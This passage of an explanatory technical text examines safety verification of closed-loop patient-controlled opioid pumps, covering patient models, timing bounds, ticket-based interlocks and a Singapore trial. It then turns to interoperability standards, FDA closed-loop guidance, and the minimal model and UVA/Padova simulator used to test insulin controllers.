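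In 2011, Lee planned a mock submission to the FDA, which would have tested the evidence without a real product at stake. The public files at the University of Minnesota's *Generic Patient Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump Project* include requirements, models, proofs and generated code, but the page was last modified in October 2015. Arney and colleagues expected that comparing their model with a real pump would require a manufacturer's cooperation, which would be difficult to get. The studies on commercial hardware avoided needing that cooperation by replacing the controller of a used pump or working out the interface's behaviour from outside. A company could have used the requirements without announcing it, so the lack of a record does not prove that none did.

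## A safety interlock for patient-controlled painkiller pumps

A PCA pump can follow its specification and still deliver an overdose if someone programs or loads it wrongly, misjudges the patient's tolerance or presses the button on the patient's behalf. Pressing it for the patient removes a natural safeguard, because patients who become drowsy on opioids tend to stop pressing.

The safe dose also differs from person to person. The review *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* lists old age, obesity, untreated sleep apnoea, smoking and heart or lung disease among the factors that raise the risk. Kidney or liver impairment also raises the risk by changing how the body processes opioids. The danger is greatest in the first 24 hours after surgery, while some of the anaesthetic is still acting.

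Respiratory depression, the dangerous slowing of breathing that opioids cause, affects about 2.3% of PCA patients, according to *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents*. Nurses look for it with spot checks, but a check rouses the patient, who then breathes faster and seems more alert. The checks are also far apart. A patient whose vital signs are charted every four hours goes unmonitored more than 90% of the time, according to a patient safety foundation cited in *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* (Sng, Tan and colleagues, 2020).

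### A supervisor that can stop the pump

*Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems* (Arney, Pajic and colleagues, 2010) studies an interlock that continuously monitors the patient. A pulse oximeter clipped to the finger measures heart rate and SpO2, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It sends both readings over a network to a supervisor, a computer program that can stop the pump. Unless stopped, the pump delivers the painkiller at its background rate, plus any boluses the patient requests. The design follows the Integrated Clinical Environment, a standard architecture for connecting bedside devices.

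The supervisor divides the possible readings into regions. In the critical region the patient is in immediate danger, so the system must never let the patient reach it. The alarming region surrounds it and covers readings that are worrying but not yet dangerous. The supervisor stops the pump as soon as the readings enter the alarming region. The pump stops too late if that region is too narrow, and harmless dips in the readings keep interrupting the patient's pain relief if it is too wide. Lee and colleagues say the case study did not try to set the exact boundaries.

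### Equations for the drug and for its effect

Proving that the pump stops in time requires knowing how quickly a patient can deteriorate. In *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* (2012), Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues built a two-part patient model. The pharmacokinetic part describes how the infusion rate determines the drug concentration in the blood, and the pharmacodynamic part describes how that concentration changes the vital signs.

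For the pharmacokinetics they used a simplified model of intravenous anaesthetic drugs, which Lee and colleagues trace to a 2003 work by Bequette. It has three compartments instead of the single one in the first section. The drug enters and leaves the body through a central compartment, which includes the blood, and moves between it and two others that represent body tissues. In the standard form of such a model, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ as the amounts of drug in the three compartments, the equations are:

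dx₁/dt = u − (k₁₀ + k₁₂ + k₁₃)x₁ + k₂₁x₂ + k₃₁x₃

dx₂/dt = k₁₂x₁ − k₂₁x₂

dx₃/dt = k₁₃x₁ − k₃₁x₃

Here u is the infusion rate, k₁₀ is the rate at which the body eliminates the drug, and the other constants are the rates of transfer between compartments. Dividing x₁ by the volume of the central compartment gives the concentration in the blood.

The researchers represented different patients by giving each parameter a range instead of a fixed value. Each combination of values within the ranges is one virtual patient. This covers differences between people, but because each virtual patient's values stay constant, it does not necessarily cover a person whose kidneys begin to fail during the infusion.

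The pharmacodynamic part is much cruder. Pajic and colleagues assumed a linear relationship between drug concentration and vital signs, so that each additional microgram per litre lowers SpO2 by the same amount. According to Lee and colleagues, Pajic's group did this to avoid the complexity of pharmacodynamics in work meant as a proof of concept.

### How long the patient has

The quantity the proof needs is t_crit, the shortest time in which a patient can pass from the edge of the alarming region to the edge of the critical one. Mangharam and Pappas, in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, a set of slides on the project, derive it for a simple case in which SpO2 falls along an exponential curve:

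SpO2(t) = S_min + D e^(−αt)

S_min is the level that SpO2 approaches if nothing changes, D is how far above that level it starts, and α sets the speed of the fall. Let H₁ be the SpO2 level at which the alarming region begins and H₂ the level at which the critical region begins. The curve crosses H₁ when D e^(−αt) equals H₁ − S_min, and H₂ when it equals H₂ − S_min. Dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms gives the time between the crossings:

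t_crit = (1/α) ln((H₁ − S_min)/(H₂ − S_min))

The slides describe H₁ as the heart rate and H₂ as SpO2, but the formula makes sense only if both are levels of the same reading.

Suppose the alarming region begins at 90%, the critical region begins at 80%, and SpO2 is heading for 70%. The ratio in the formula is then 20/10, and its logarithm is about 0.69. A patient with α = 0.01 per second has 69 seconds before becoming critical, and one with α = 0.05 has about 14. If SpO2 were heading for 85%, the patient would never become critical and the formula would not apply.

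When the parameters are uncertain, t_crit must be the minimum over all permitted combinations. For models too complex to solve by hand, Mangharam and Pappas propose estimating t_crit by simulation.

### Two models and one number between them

Pajic and colleagues built a detailed Simulink model of the loop, including the pump, the oximeter, the supervisor and equations describing the patient. Each simulation follows one patient through one sequence of events, so it cannot cover every moment at which a message might arrive late. UPPAAL can explore all those timings, but it cannot analyze the patient equations.

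They connected the two by passing timing information from the detailed model to a network of timed automata. The main fact about the patient in the automata is that nobody gets from alarming to critical in less than t_crit, so the automata can leave out the drug concentration. Any patient in the abstract model can deteriorate as fast as the most fragile virtual patient, so the patient above with 69 seconds to spare counts as having only 14. This makes the abstract model conservative, so a proof that the pump always stops in time also holds for the detailed model.

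UPPAAL then checked the whole loop, including the network, for three properties:

- the patient never enters the critical region;
- whenever SpO2 falls below the alarm threshold, the pump eventually stops;
- whenever SpO2 falls below a level labelled the pain threshold, it eventually rises again.

Like the pause alarm in the GPCA work, the second property sets no deadline, so the protection comes from the first. In the slides, the formula for the first property uses a variable called "samplebuffer". If that variable holds the oximeter's latest sample, as its name suggests, the UPPAAL proof is about the oximeter's reading, which can lag behind the oxygen level in the patient's blood.

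### The timing condition

The pump stops in time if the delays around the loop add up to no more than t_crit. Mangharam and Pappas use these worst-case values:

| Source of delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Pulse oximeter | 1 s |
| Network | 0.5 s |
| Supervisor | 0.2 s |
| Pump processing | 0.1 s |
| Stopping the pump | 2 s |
| Total | 3.8 s |

Readings and commands both cross the network, so the half second has to cover both transmissions. If it covers only one, the total is 4.3 seconds.

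Stopping the pump does not remove the drug already in the body. In a handout made from a different version of the slides, Mangharam and Pappas add 10 seconds for "patient inertia", the time the drug takes to affect the patient, which brings the total to 13.8 seconds.

With the example's thresholds, a patient with α = 0.05 has 13.9 seconds, a tenth of a second more than the condition requires. A patient with α = 0.06 has 11.6 seconds and may become critical before the pump's action takes effect. Starting the alarming region at 94% instead of 90% would give the second patient 14.6 seconds, enough to satisfy the condition, but the pump would stop more often for patients who were in no danger.

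### When the stop command is lost

The sum accounts for a late message but not a lost one. In the simplest design, the pump runs until the supervisor tells it to stop. If the network fails just as the patient enters the alarming region, the pump keeps delivering opioid, and resending the command over the broken network will not help. Arney, Pajic and colleagues found that a simple controller from earlier literature could not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures, and they described a more complex one that could.

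Mangharam and Pappas replace start and stop commands with permission to run for a limited time. The supervisor renews the permission while the readings are good. If the network fails, the pump receives no renewal and stops when its permission runs out. This works because, when something fails, it is safer for an opioid pump to stop than to keep running, at least for a while.

The supervisor must therefore work out how long the pump can run unsupervised without endangering the patient. For example, on a steady 2 milligrams an hour, the drug concentration in the slow eliminator from the first section climbs towards 200 micrograms per litre, and the danger line is at 100. If the concentration is 90 when the supervisor renews the permission, it will reach the danger line after (1/0.1) × ln((200 − 90)/(200 − 100)) hours, or about 57 minutes, so the supervisor might allow 50 minutes.

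In the patient with k = 0.05 from the first section, the concentration climbs towards 400. Starting from 90, it crosses the line after 39 minutes, before the 50 minutes are over, and any bolus would shorten that time. The patient model therefore has to predict the patient's state for the whole period of the permission, whereas in the timing condition it only has to be right about what happens between an alarm and a stop. The supervisor also doesn't measure the concentration from which this prediction starts.

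Permissions that expire sooner reduce this risk but make brief network faults more likely to interrupt pain relief. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a later system that sends each device a list of modes for the coming rounds. A device that misses an update moves to the next mode on its list, and after the last one it switches to a fail-safe mode. This lets the supervisor plan a gradual move to fail-safe mode in case it loses contact with a pump.

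### What the time bound leaves out

The UPPAAL proof holds only if t_crit is a lower limit for every patient. If the researchers find it by simulating a finite number of virtual patients, the shortest time they see may be longer than the true minimum, because they may not have tried the most fragile combination of parameters. More simulations can only lower the figure. mLAB says the method also uses robust-control techniques, which can calculate a limit for a whole range of parameter values. That is better evidence, but it still depends on the ranges and the form of the equations.

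The link between drug concentration and vital signs looks like the weakest part of the model. In a three-compartment model of this kind, the concentration in the blood starts to fall as soon as the infusion stops. If SpO2 depends linearly on that concentration, it starts to recover at the same moment. But opioids slow breathing by acting on the brain, and the drug takes time to get there, so a patient can keep deteriorating for a while after the pump has stopped.

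The extra 10 seconds in the handout may be meant to allow for this, but that is probably far too short. PCA pumps enforce a lockout interval between boluses so that each dose can take effect before the patient asks for another. Sng and colleagues started with a lockout of seven minutes. If a bolus delivered just before the alarm takes that long to act, the delay is over 400 seconds, and the faster patients in the example would be critical long before it ended. To protect them, the supervisor would have to act on a much earlier warning or limit in advance how much drug could still be on its way to the brain.

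Lee and colleagues point out that blood oxygen (SpO2) may not fall until late in respiratory failure, after the patient has come to harm. The problem is worse for patients on supplementary oxygen, as many are after surgery. Sng and colleagues warn that the extra oxygen can keep SpO2 normal while the patient breathes too little. The timing condition counts time only from when the reading enters the alarming region, so it leaves out the period when breathing was failing but the reading still looked normal.

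Capnography, which measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out, can detect the problem much sooner, though it costs more. The review of PCA in children cites a study of 201 children in a recovery unit, in which staff intervened more effectively against respiratory depression when they had capnography. A supervisor could use both sensors, but its designers would need a new patient model that relates opioid dose to exhaled carbon dioxide.

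The oximeter's error can also depend on the patient. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* mentions calibration errors in people with darker skin, which lead staff to miss low oxygen levels. If an oximeter reads 3 points too high, an alarm set for 90% sounds at a true level of 87%, and the patient with α = 0.05 has 10.6 seconds left instead of 13.9. A faster network would not correct this error, and a proof that assumes accurate readings would not reveal it.

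Even the boundary of the critical region is only a rough measure of danger. Lee and colleagues observe that a brief spike in drug concentration may do less harm than a lower level that lasts longer.

### An argument that the interlock makes things no worse

In *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems*, Feng, King and colleagues (2014) make the more modest claim that the closed loop is at least as safe against overdose as the same pump alone. They assume that the pump already has its own safety case and that the oximeter behaves the same when connected to the loop. To support the claim, they argue that the loop's new risks are acceptable, that it reduces some of the pump's existing risks, and that this benefit outweighs the new risks.

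They call each time-limited permission a ticket, and identify four new hazards:

- The supervisor sends a wrong ticket, for instance because of a faulty sensor reading. If the pump handles tickets correctly, a ticket can never make it infuse faster, or at a time when it would otherwise be idle, so the patient gets no more drug than from the pump alone.
- A ticket does not arrive. The pump continues until its current ticket or the prescription runs out, which again gives the patient no more than the pump alone.
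- The pump misreads a ticket and does not stop when it should. Feng and colleagues would answer this with formal verification of the pump's software.
- Caregivers change their behaviour. They may check the patient less often, or prescribe more aggressively because they trust the system to correct itself.

The answers to the first two hazards are strong because they need no patient model. The interlock can only withhold drug, so it cannot cause an overdose, however badly the model describes the patient. An engineer can prove this about the pump's software the same way as the GPCA properties.

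However, the comparison holds only if everything else stays the same, and the fourth hazard is that something else will change. If a nurse starts checking every three hours instead of every hour, a patient whose overdose the oximeter misses is worse off than before. Feng and colleagues rely on staff training and an alarm that signals when the closed loop has failed to address this hazard. These measures are much weaker evidence of safety than a proof, and this hazard may be the most likely way for the interlock to do harm.

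Feng and colleagues present the work as a preliminary proposal and do not develop its claims about benefit. To show that the loop prevents overdoses, someone would have to establish that the pump stops early enough in real patients, which raises the same questions about t_crit. The goal also covers only overdose, so an interlock that stopped the pump every few minutes and left the patient in severe pain would satisfy it.

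### Nineteen patients in Singapore

The Penn group built its system using real devices where possible and its own pump prototype. According to a poster by Pajic and colleagues, the system won first place among the scientific exhibits at the American Society of Anesthesiologists' 2007 meeting. Sng and colleagues went further by trying a similar idea on patients at a women's hospital in Singapore in 2017. Their pump, designed by the company Innovfusion, monitored SpO2 and heart rate and gave 1 milligram of morphine per bolus.

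The pump paused when a reading crossed a safety threshold. If the reading recovered, the pump restarted with a longer lockout; otherwise it sounded an alarm. A critically abnormal reading triggered an emergency stop, after which a doctor or nurse had to review the patient and restart the pump by hand. The pump also paused if it received no reading for 15 seconds, so losing the signal left it in a safe state, as in the Penn design.

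Of the 19 patients, 14 had at least one safety pause and 10 had an emergency stop. Those who had pauses typically had five, and one patient had 21. The interlock does not seem to have reduced pain relief much. After 24 hours, the median pain score was 0 out of 10 at rest and 3 when moving, and all the patients were satisfied. No patient had a clinically significant breathing problem.

It is hard to tell whether the interlock prevented any respiratory depression. If 2.3% of PCA patients develop it, a group of 19 on ordinary pumps would have no cases about 64% of the time. The trial had no comparison group, and it excluded people with sleep apnoea or a history of significant lung disease, who are among those most in need of protection. Sng and colleagues' patients typically spent 1.9% of the time below 95% SpO2, while patients in an earlier study spent about 65% of the first night after surgery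 below that level. Sng and colleagues suggest that the pump may explain the difference, but the two studies involved different patients, so other explanations are just as plausible.

The trial shows how much the timing assumptions depend on the equipment. The Singapore pump averaged its readings over 15 seconds, which helps smooth out noise from a moving finger. The Penn calculation allows 1 second for the oximeter. Replacing that with 15 seconds raises the total from 13.8 to 27.8 seconds, twice the time the fragile patient in the example has. Even with averaging, signal interference could cause false alerts. Sng and colleagues plan to refine the sensors and add a measurement of breathing rate.

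## Closed loops assembled from separate devices at the bedside

The pump in the Singapore trial monitored the patient and stopped itself. A hospital that wants the same protection using equipment it already owns might connect one company's oximeter to another's pump and run a third company's application to supervise them. Each company has tested its own product, but nobody has verified the combination, and perhaps nobody has built it before.

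Lee and colleagues call a combination of devices connected at the bedside a virtual medical device, because it exists only after a clinician has connected the parts. Regulators normally assess a complete system, which works for an aircraft or a pacemaker because one company assembles the whole product. Ten oximeters, ten pumps and five applications make 500 combinations, and a software update to one pump changes 50 of them.

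When devices are not coordinated automatically, staff have to coordinate them by hand. During surgery, for example, they may pause a patient's ventilator so that moving lungs do not blur an X-ray. *Prototyping Closed Loop Physiologic Control With the Medical Device Coordination Framework* (King, Arney and colleagues, 2010) cites a patient who died because the anaesthetist, distracted by dropped film and a jammed operating table, forgot to restart the ventilator. An application could restart it automatically, but Lee and colleagues consider it safer for the ventilator to report its state, so that the X-ray machine can take the picture in the natural pause after a breath out. The ventilator then keeps running, but the two machines have to be synchronised much more closely.

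### The Integrated Clinical Environment standard

The Medical Device "Plug-and-Play" programme (MD PnP), directed by the physician Julian Goldman, collected over 50 such situations from clinicians. Its work led to the Integrated Clinical Environment (ICE) standard. According to MD PnP's *ICE Standard*, the standards body ASTM International began drafting it in 2006. ASTM published the standard in 2009 as F2761. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) later took it over and reissued its text unchanged as AAMI 2700-1, *Medical Devices and Medical Systems* (2019).

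The architecture has four main parts:

- Through the device interface, each device supplies a machine-readable description of what it measures and which commands it accepts.
- The network controller keeps track of the connected devices and carries their data and commands.
- The supervisor runs the applications, such as a PCA interlock, and keeps them from interfering with one another.
- The data logger records what happened, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

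ICE is purely an architectural standard, as Lee and colleagues point out, and does not give detailed requirements for these parts. The committee planned four more documents, covering network control and the equipment interface, device models, supervision, and safe integration. The next to appear was instead AAMI's *Medical devices and medical systems* (2022), on data logging. The series therefore had detailed requirements for logging, which helps investigators reconstruct accidents, before it had any for the device models that should help prevent them.

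Unlike the 2014 pacemaker workshop, the 2019 committee included manufacturers' employees, from GE Healthcare, Philips, Medtronic and Dräger. FDA staff were also members.

### Three ways to build it

The IEEE 11073 family of standards covers communication between medical devices. Lee and colleagues judged in 2016 that it let devices exchange and interpret data but did not adequately support coordination and control. Under its newer branch, Service-oriented Device Connectivity (SDC), devices find each other on an ordinary hospital network, describe their measurements, settings and alarms in a common format, and can also accept commands from outside. IEEE issued the core SDC standards between 2016 and 2018 and later added requirements that divide responsibility for safety among participating devices. SDC devices can communicate directly, without the supervisor that ICE puts in charge.

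OpenICE and the Medical Device Coordination Framework (MDCF) are open-source platforms based on the ICE architecture. The MD PnP programme developed OpenICE, which uses adapters to connect existing devices that use proprietary protocols. Kansas State University and the University of Pennsylvania developed the MDCF, which researchers have used to work out how a platform could check a combination of devices before letting it run.

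### Verifying the parts separately

The safety argument resembles the component contracts that Murugesan and colleagues used inside a single pump:

1. The application's developer lists what the application needs from the devices and the network, and proves it safe with any devices and network that meet those needs.
2. Each device maker shows that its product does what its description declares.
3. When a clinician tries to start the application, the platform compares the needs with the declarations and refuses to start if anything falls short.

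If all three steps are sound, the assembled loop has the property the developer proved, even if nobody has tried that combination. In the example above, companies would verify 25 products instead of 500 combinations. The last step, called admission control, only compares declarations, so the platform can do it at the bedside. The MDCF's application manager also reserves the computing and network capacity the application needs.

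Suppose a developer has proved an interlock safe if the pump stops within 5 seconds of the patient's SpO2 falling below 90%. The platform compares these figures:

| Longest time | Application needs | Declared |
|---|---|---|
| Between oximeter readings | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| To deliver a reading | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
| For the application to decide | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| To deliver the stop command | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |
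| For the pump to stop | 2.1 s | 2.0 s |
| Total | 4.3 s | 3.3 s |

Every declared time is short enough, so the platform starts the application.

### The property nobody declared

Now suppose each reading is an average over the last 15 seconds, as in the Singapore pump. If the patient's SpO2 falls steadily by half a percentage point per second, the average lags by half its window, or 7.5 seconds. The pump may then stop as late as 10.8 seconds after the true level passes 90%, by which time that level has fallen to 84.6%. A sudden drop to just under 90% would take almost the full 15 seconds to bring the average below 90%.

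All the declarations are true, and the platform compared them correctly. The mistake is that the proof relied on each reading describing the patient's current state, while the developer's list covered only how often readings arrive. A better requirement would be that each reading equal the patient's true SpO2, within a stated error, at some moment in the last L seconds. An average lies between the highest and lowest values in its window, so a continuously changing SpO2 must have equalled the average at some moment during those 15 seconds. L = 15 could therefore be truthfully declared for this oximeter, and the platform would reject it for an application that needs L = 1.

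That requirement is harder to check, because it relates the reading to the patient's blood, not just to the network. Other omissions are possible. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guidance document for manufacturers, lists a sensor's response time separately from its update rate. It also lists calibration drift, loss of accuracy at low readings, and how the sensor reports a poor signal. For pumps, FDA recommends showing accuracy over periods no longer than the interval between the algorithm's decisions. A pump that delivers the right amount over an hour may still deliver it unevenly from minute to minute.

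A platform can check only the properties that its description language can express. Noticing that a property is missing takes knowledge of the devices and of medicine, just as noticing that a pacemaker model lacked backward conduction took knowledge of the heart.

The patient's body can also connect two applications that exchange no messages. FDA gives the example of one loop that controls blood pressure with a drug while another controls the depth of anaesthesia. Anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, so the second loop can affect what the first is controlling. Separate proofs for the two loops do not cover this interaction unless each proof accounts for the other loop's effects. The MDCF's application manager is supposed to flag such interactions, but it could do so only if somebody had described the relevant physiology.

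### A prototype at a trade show

In October 2009, King and colleagues demonstrated a closed-loop PCA application on the MDCF at a health technology conference. The pulse oximeter was real, but a programmable signal generator replaced the patient's finger. The pump, the breathing monitor and the patient were simulated in software. The simulated patient's breathing rate, heart rate and SpO2 fell as the amount of opioid in the body rose. The pump needed tickets like those in the previous section, each lasting one second.

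King and colleagues wrote several versions of the guard, the component that issues the tickets. The first stopped issuing them when any vital sign left its permitted range. Another stopped only when data from both monitors were out of range at once, so that a loose finger clip would not interrupt pain relief. They could switch between versions on the conference floor in minutes, because their tools checked automatically that the connections between components matched. But these two versions use the same vital signs, so that check does not show which is safer. The second would keep the pump running while SpO2 fell, as long as the breathing rate stayed in range.

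The guard might also rely on outdated readings. It stores the latest value of each vital sign and repeats its check whenever any of them is updated. King and colleagues describe no check on the age of the stored values. If the oximeter stopped reporting after a normal reading, updates from the breathing monitor, which arrive ten times a second, could cause the guard to keep issuing tickets based on the old SpO2 value. The platform periodically checks that devices are still connected, which might catch the fault. Even if it did not, the patient would be no worse off than with an ordinary pump, which was the safety requirement the group had set.

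King and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had rigorously analysed the MDCF's reliability. They argue that the PCA loop could still be safe because the pump turns off if the platform or network fails, but that turning off the pump may not work for insulin. For wider use of the platform, they want proof that it delivers urgent messages on time, does not lose critical ones and keeps out unauthorised users.

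Hatcliff and Lee (2012), in *Infrastructure and Technology Innovations for Medical Device Coordination*, still listed verification of the platform as a research problem, including whether it implements admission control correctly. By 2016, Lee and colleagues said applications could rely on limits on message delay, but they gave no proof of those limits. A fault in the platform is especially serious because every application's safety argument depends on the platform.

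### What the FDA asks of a closed loop

FDA's non-binding guidance covers ventilators, anaesthesia machines, insulin systems and other devices that adjust treatment using a measurement of the patient. FDA warns that a sensor accurate enough to use alone may not be accurate enough to control treatment. Approving each device separately therefore does not establish that the combination is safe.

The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how the response to treatment varies between patients and within one patient, and to show that the loop meets its specification in foreseeable worst cases. They can use people, animals or computer models to do this. The recommended methods include testing how sensitive the loop is to all combinations of its adjustable settings, but the guidance does not require a formal proof.

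Several FDA recommendations concern problems that appear only after the loop is closed. If a device keeps blood pressure normal by steadily increasing a drug, the monitor's alarm does not sound while the patient gets worse. FDA therefore recommends showing staff how much treatment the device is giving. It also recommends that fallback modes allow for the time a person needs to react, and that manufacturers watch for changes other companies make to components of the loop. For example, a platform that compared only update rates would not detect an oximeter update that lengthened the averaging time.

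For devices in an integrated clinical environment (ICE), FDA recommends the ICE standards and a separate safety standard for interoperability, AAMI/UL 2800-1. The guidance is written for a manufacturer responsible for the whole closed loop, but when a nurse assembles the loop, it is less clear who that manufacturer is. In 2016, Lee and colleagues found no agreement on whether regulators should certify components separately, require particular standards or rely on outside certifiers.

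### Sensors, pumps and algorithms for diabetes

For diabetes, the FDA has put the component approach into practice by creating a separate device class for each part of the loop:

| Part | Device class | First product |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Dexcom G6, 2018 |
| Insulin pump | Alternate controller enabled infusion pump | Tandem t:slim X2, 2019 |
| Dosing algorithm | Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Tandem Control-IQ, 2019 |

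The rules for the sensor class set minimum accuracy standards that every maker must meet. For example, a study must show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of readings are within 20% of a comparison blood measurement. No reading in the study may be below 70 milligrams per decilitre when the blood measurement is above 180. The rules for the algorithm class require the maker to specify the performance required of connected sensors and pumps, to have a strategy for ensuring that performance, and to keep treatment safe if communication fails. These requirements resemble the steps of the compositional argument, but the evidence comes from tests and clinical data rather than a proof.

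The 87% figure also does not limit how the errors cluster. A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. If 12% of them are more than 20% off, that is about 35 readings, which could be scattered through the day or come in a row and mislead the algorithm for nearly three hours. An algorithm's developer has to consider both patterns.

People now use such loops every day at home, but each pump works only with certain sensors. Companies announce which pairs they support, and a new pair often requires new software. Tandem's pump worked with Dexcom's G6 sensor, and an update in late 2023 added the G7. The separate classes have made it easier for companies to combine approved parts, but the companies still need to test them together. The 2025 recall, in which Tandem's software miscalculated the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data, involved this kind of connection.

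Diabetes is probably an easier case than intensive care. The loop usually controls one measurement with one drug, and blood sugar changes over minutes instead of seconds. If the sensor signal disappears, the pump can return to the preset insulin rate the wearer used before the algorithm took over.

### Hospitals still mostly share data

In 2010, King and colleagues reported that FDA rules largely restricted connected hospital devices to sending data to displays and records. The 2023 guidance gives companies a way to submit closed loops for review, including those assembled from interoperable devices. Commercial incentives may be a bigger obstacle. Lee and colleagues observe that manufacturers can profit from selling a matching suite of devices, while making them compatible with competitors' devices adds cost and regulatory work. Products that support SDC are on the market, but they mainly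 share readings and alarms.

Closed-loop control has also advanced in implants, where one company can design the sensing and the treatment together. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) applies FDA's recommendations to nerve and brain stimulators for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and chronic pain. A doctor sets the limits and the device adjusts the stimulation within them. At the bedside, a PCA loop assembled from different makers' devices still appears to be a research prototype.

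## The virtual diabetes patients used to test insulin controllers

The designers of the opioid interlock had to assume how a patient's oxygen level would respond to the drug, but diabetes researchers could measure how glucose moves through the body after a meal. Groups at the Universities of Virginia and Padova used such measurements to build the UVA/Padova simulator, a program with 300 virtual patients. All of them have type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops making insulin. Since 2008 the FDA has accepted the simulator in place of animal trials for testing insulin controllers.

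### The minimal model

In 1979 Richard Bergman and Claudio Cobelli looked for the simplest equations that could describe how blood glucose returns to normal after an injection of glucose. The core of their minimal model is:

dG/dt = −(S_G + X)G + S_G G_b

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₂S_I(I − I_b)

G and I are the blood concentrations of glucose and insulin, and G_b and I_b are their resting levels. X is the strength of insulin's effect at a given moment. S_G measures how strongly glucose returns to its resting level without extra insulin. S_I, the insulin sensitivity, measures how much effect a given amount of insulin eventually has, and p₂ sets how fast that effect builds up and fades.

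The model needs the second equation because insulin acts with a delay. Bergman (2021), in *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation*, explains that the model was adequate only if it assumed that insulin had to enter the fluid between the cells before acting. If p₂ is 0.02 per minute, the effect takes 35 minutes to reach half its full strength and just as long to fade by half. As with opioids, insulin already in the body keeps working after the pump stops.

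Suppose S_G is 0.02 per minute, the resting glucose level is 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), and a steady amount of extra insulin brings X to 0.02. Glucose then settles at 120 × 0.02/(0.02 + 0.02) = 60 mg/dl, which doctors class as hypoglycaemia because it is below 70. In a patient with half the insulin sensitivity, the same insulin lowers glucose only to 80.

To estimate a person's S_I, doctors inject 300 milligrams of glucose per kilogram of body weight after an overnight fast and take blood samples for up to three hours. Early in the test, they take a sample every two to five minutes, according to *Dimensional analysis of MINMOD leads to definition of the disposition index*. Researchers needed a larger model to simulate meals, because the injection bypasses the stomach and S_I combines two effects of insulin, which makes the liver release less glucose and makes muscle and fat take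 up more.

### Tracing the glucose in a meal

Chiara Dalla Man, Cobelli and a colleague published that model in 2007. It represents the stomach by two compartments, one for solid food and one for liquid, and the gut by another. Absorbed glucose enters a compartment for the blood and moves between it and one for slower tissues such as muscle. Insulin has compartments for the liver and the blood. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, a Padova thesis, gives the full equations, including these two:

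liver production = k_p1 − k_p2 G_p − k_p3 X_L

tissue uptake = (V_m0 + V_mx X) G_t / (K_m0 + G_t)

G_p is the amount of glucose in the blood, and G_t is the amount in the slower tissues. X_L is insulin's delayed effect on the liver, and X is its delayed effect on those tissues. Two parameters, k_p3 and V_mx, thus replace the single S_I. The version for type 1 diabetes has 26 adjustable parameters and adds two compartments under the skin, which delay the insulin from the pump.

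Measurements of glucose and insulin in the blood cannot determine so many parameters. If glucose rises only slightly after a meal, the gut may have absorbed it slowly or the muscles may have taken it up quickly. The researchers therefore used tracers, which are forms of glucose with a detectable label. In one study, 204 people without diabetes ate a meal containing one tracer while two others were infused into a vein. The researchers set the infusion rates to imitate the expected flows of glucose from the gut and the liver, which kept the ratio of labelled to ordinary glucose nearly steady.

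When the ratio of tracer to liver glucose in the blood is steady, the liver's glucose release is easy to calculate. If a tracer enters the blood at 0.02 milligrams per kilogram per minute, and the blood holds 100 times as much glucose from the liver as tracer, the liver must be releasing about 2 milligrams per kilogram per minute. The researchers then calculated how much glucose the tissues took up by subtracting the change in blood glucose from the amount that entered the blood.

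Once they knew the flows, they could fit each part of the model separately. For the liver, they fed the measured glucose and insulin into the equation for glucose production and adjusted its parameters until the output matched the measured production. An error in the stomach equations could then no longer be masked by an opposite error in the liver equations. *CarbMetSim*, which describes a different simulator, adds that the data for the 2007 model also covered 14 people with type 2 diabetes. The data included no one with type 1 diabetes.

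### From 204 people to 300 virtual patients

The fitting produced a list of parameter values for each of the 204 people. The researchers used these lists to calculate the average of each parameter and the covariance matrix, which records how much each parameter varies and how closely it varies with the others. A program then drew new lists at random from a joint distribution with these averages and covariances, and each new list became a virtual patient.

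In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain that they adapted the distribution to type 1 diabetes by keeping the covariance matrix of the non-diabetic adults and changing some of the averages. For instance, they assumed that the liver releases more glucose at rest in type 1 diabetes, that children are more sensitive to insulin than adults, and that adolescents are less sensitive than adults. The 100 virtual children therefore differ from one another in much the same way as non-diabetic adults do, which is an assumption rather than a measurement.

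The correlations matter as much as the averages. Suppose the insulin sensitivities of liver and muscle both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, so that people with a responsive liver usually have responsive muscles too. Fewer than one person in 900,000 would have a liver at least 1.5 standard deviations more sensitive than average and muscles at least 1.5 standard deviations less sensitive. If the program drew the two values independently, about one virtual patient in 224 would have this combination, and a designer might make a controller needlessly cautious to protect patients who are almost never seen in reality.

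Independent sampling would also underrepresent some real patients. About one person in 29 is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average in both sensitivities when the two are correlated, but again only one in 224 when they are sampled independently. These patients are the most likely to be overdosed by an ordinary dose of insulin, so a controller tested on too few of them would look safer than it is.

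Random draws can still produce an implausible patient, so the 2013 version of the simulator screens them. It rejects:

- adults and adolescents for whom one unit of insulin covers more than 30 grams of carbohydrate, and children for whom it covers more than 40;
- patients whose glucose would settle at 300 mg/dl or less without any insulin, since they would hardly have type 1 diabetes;
- patients whose Mahalanobis distance from the average is above the 95th percentile.

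The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between parameters. In the example, a patient 1.5 standard deviations above average in both sensitivities has a squared distance of 2.5, while a patient 1.5 standard deviations above average in one and 1.5 below in the other has a squared distance of 22.5. The 95% limit on the squared distance is about 6 for two parameters, so the program keeps the first patient and rejects the second.

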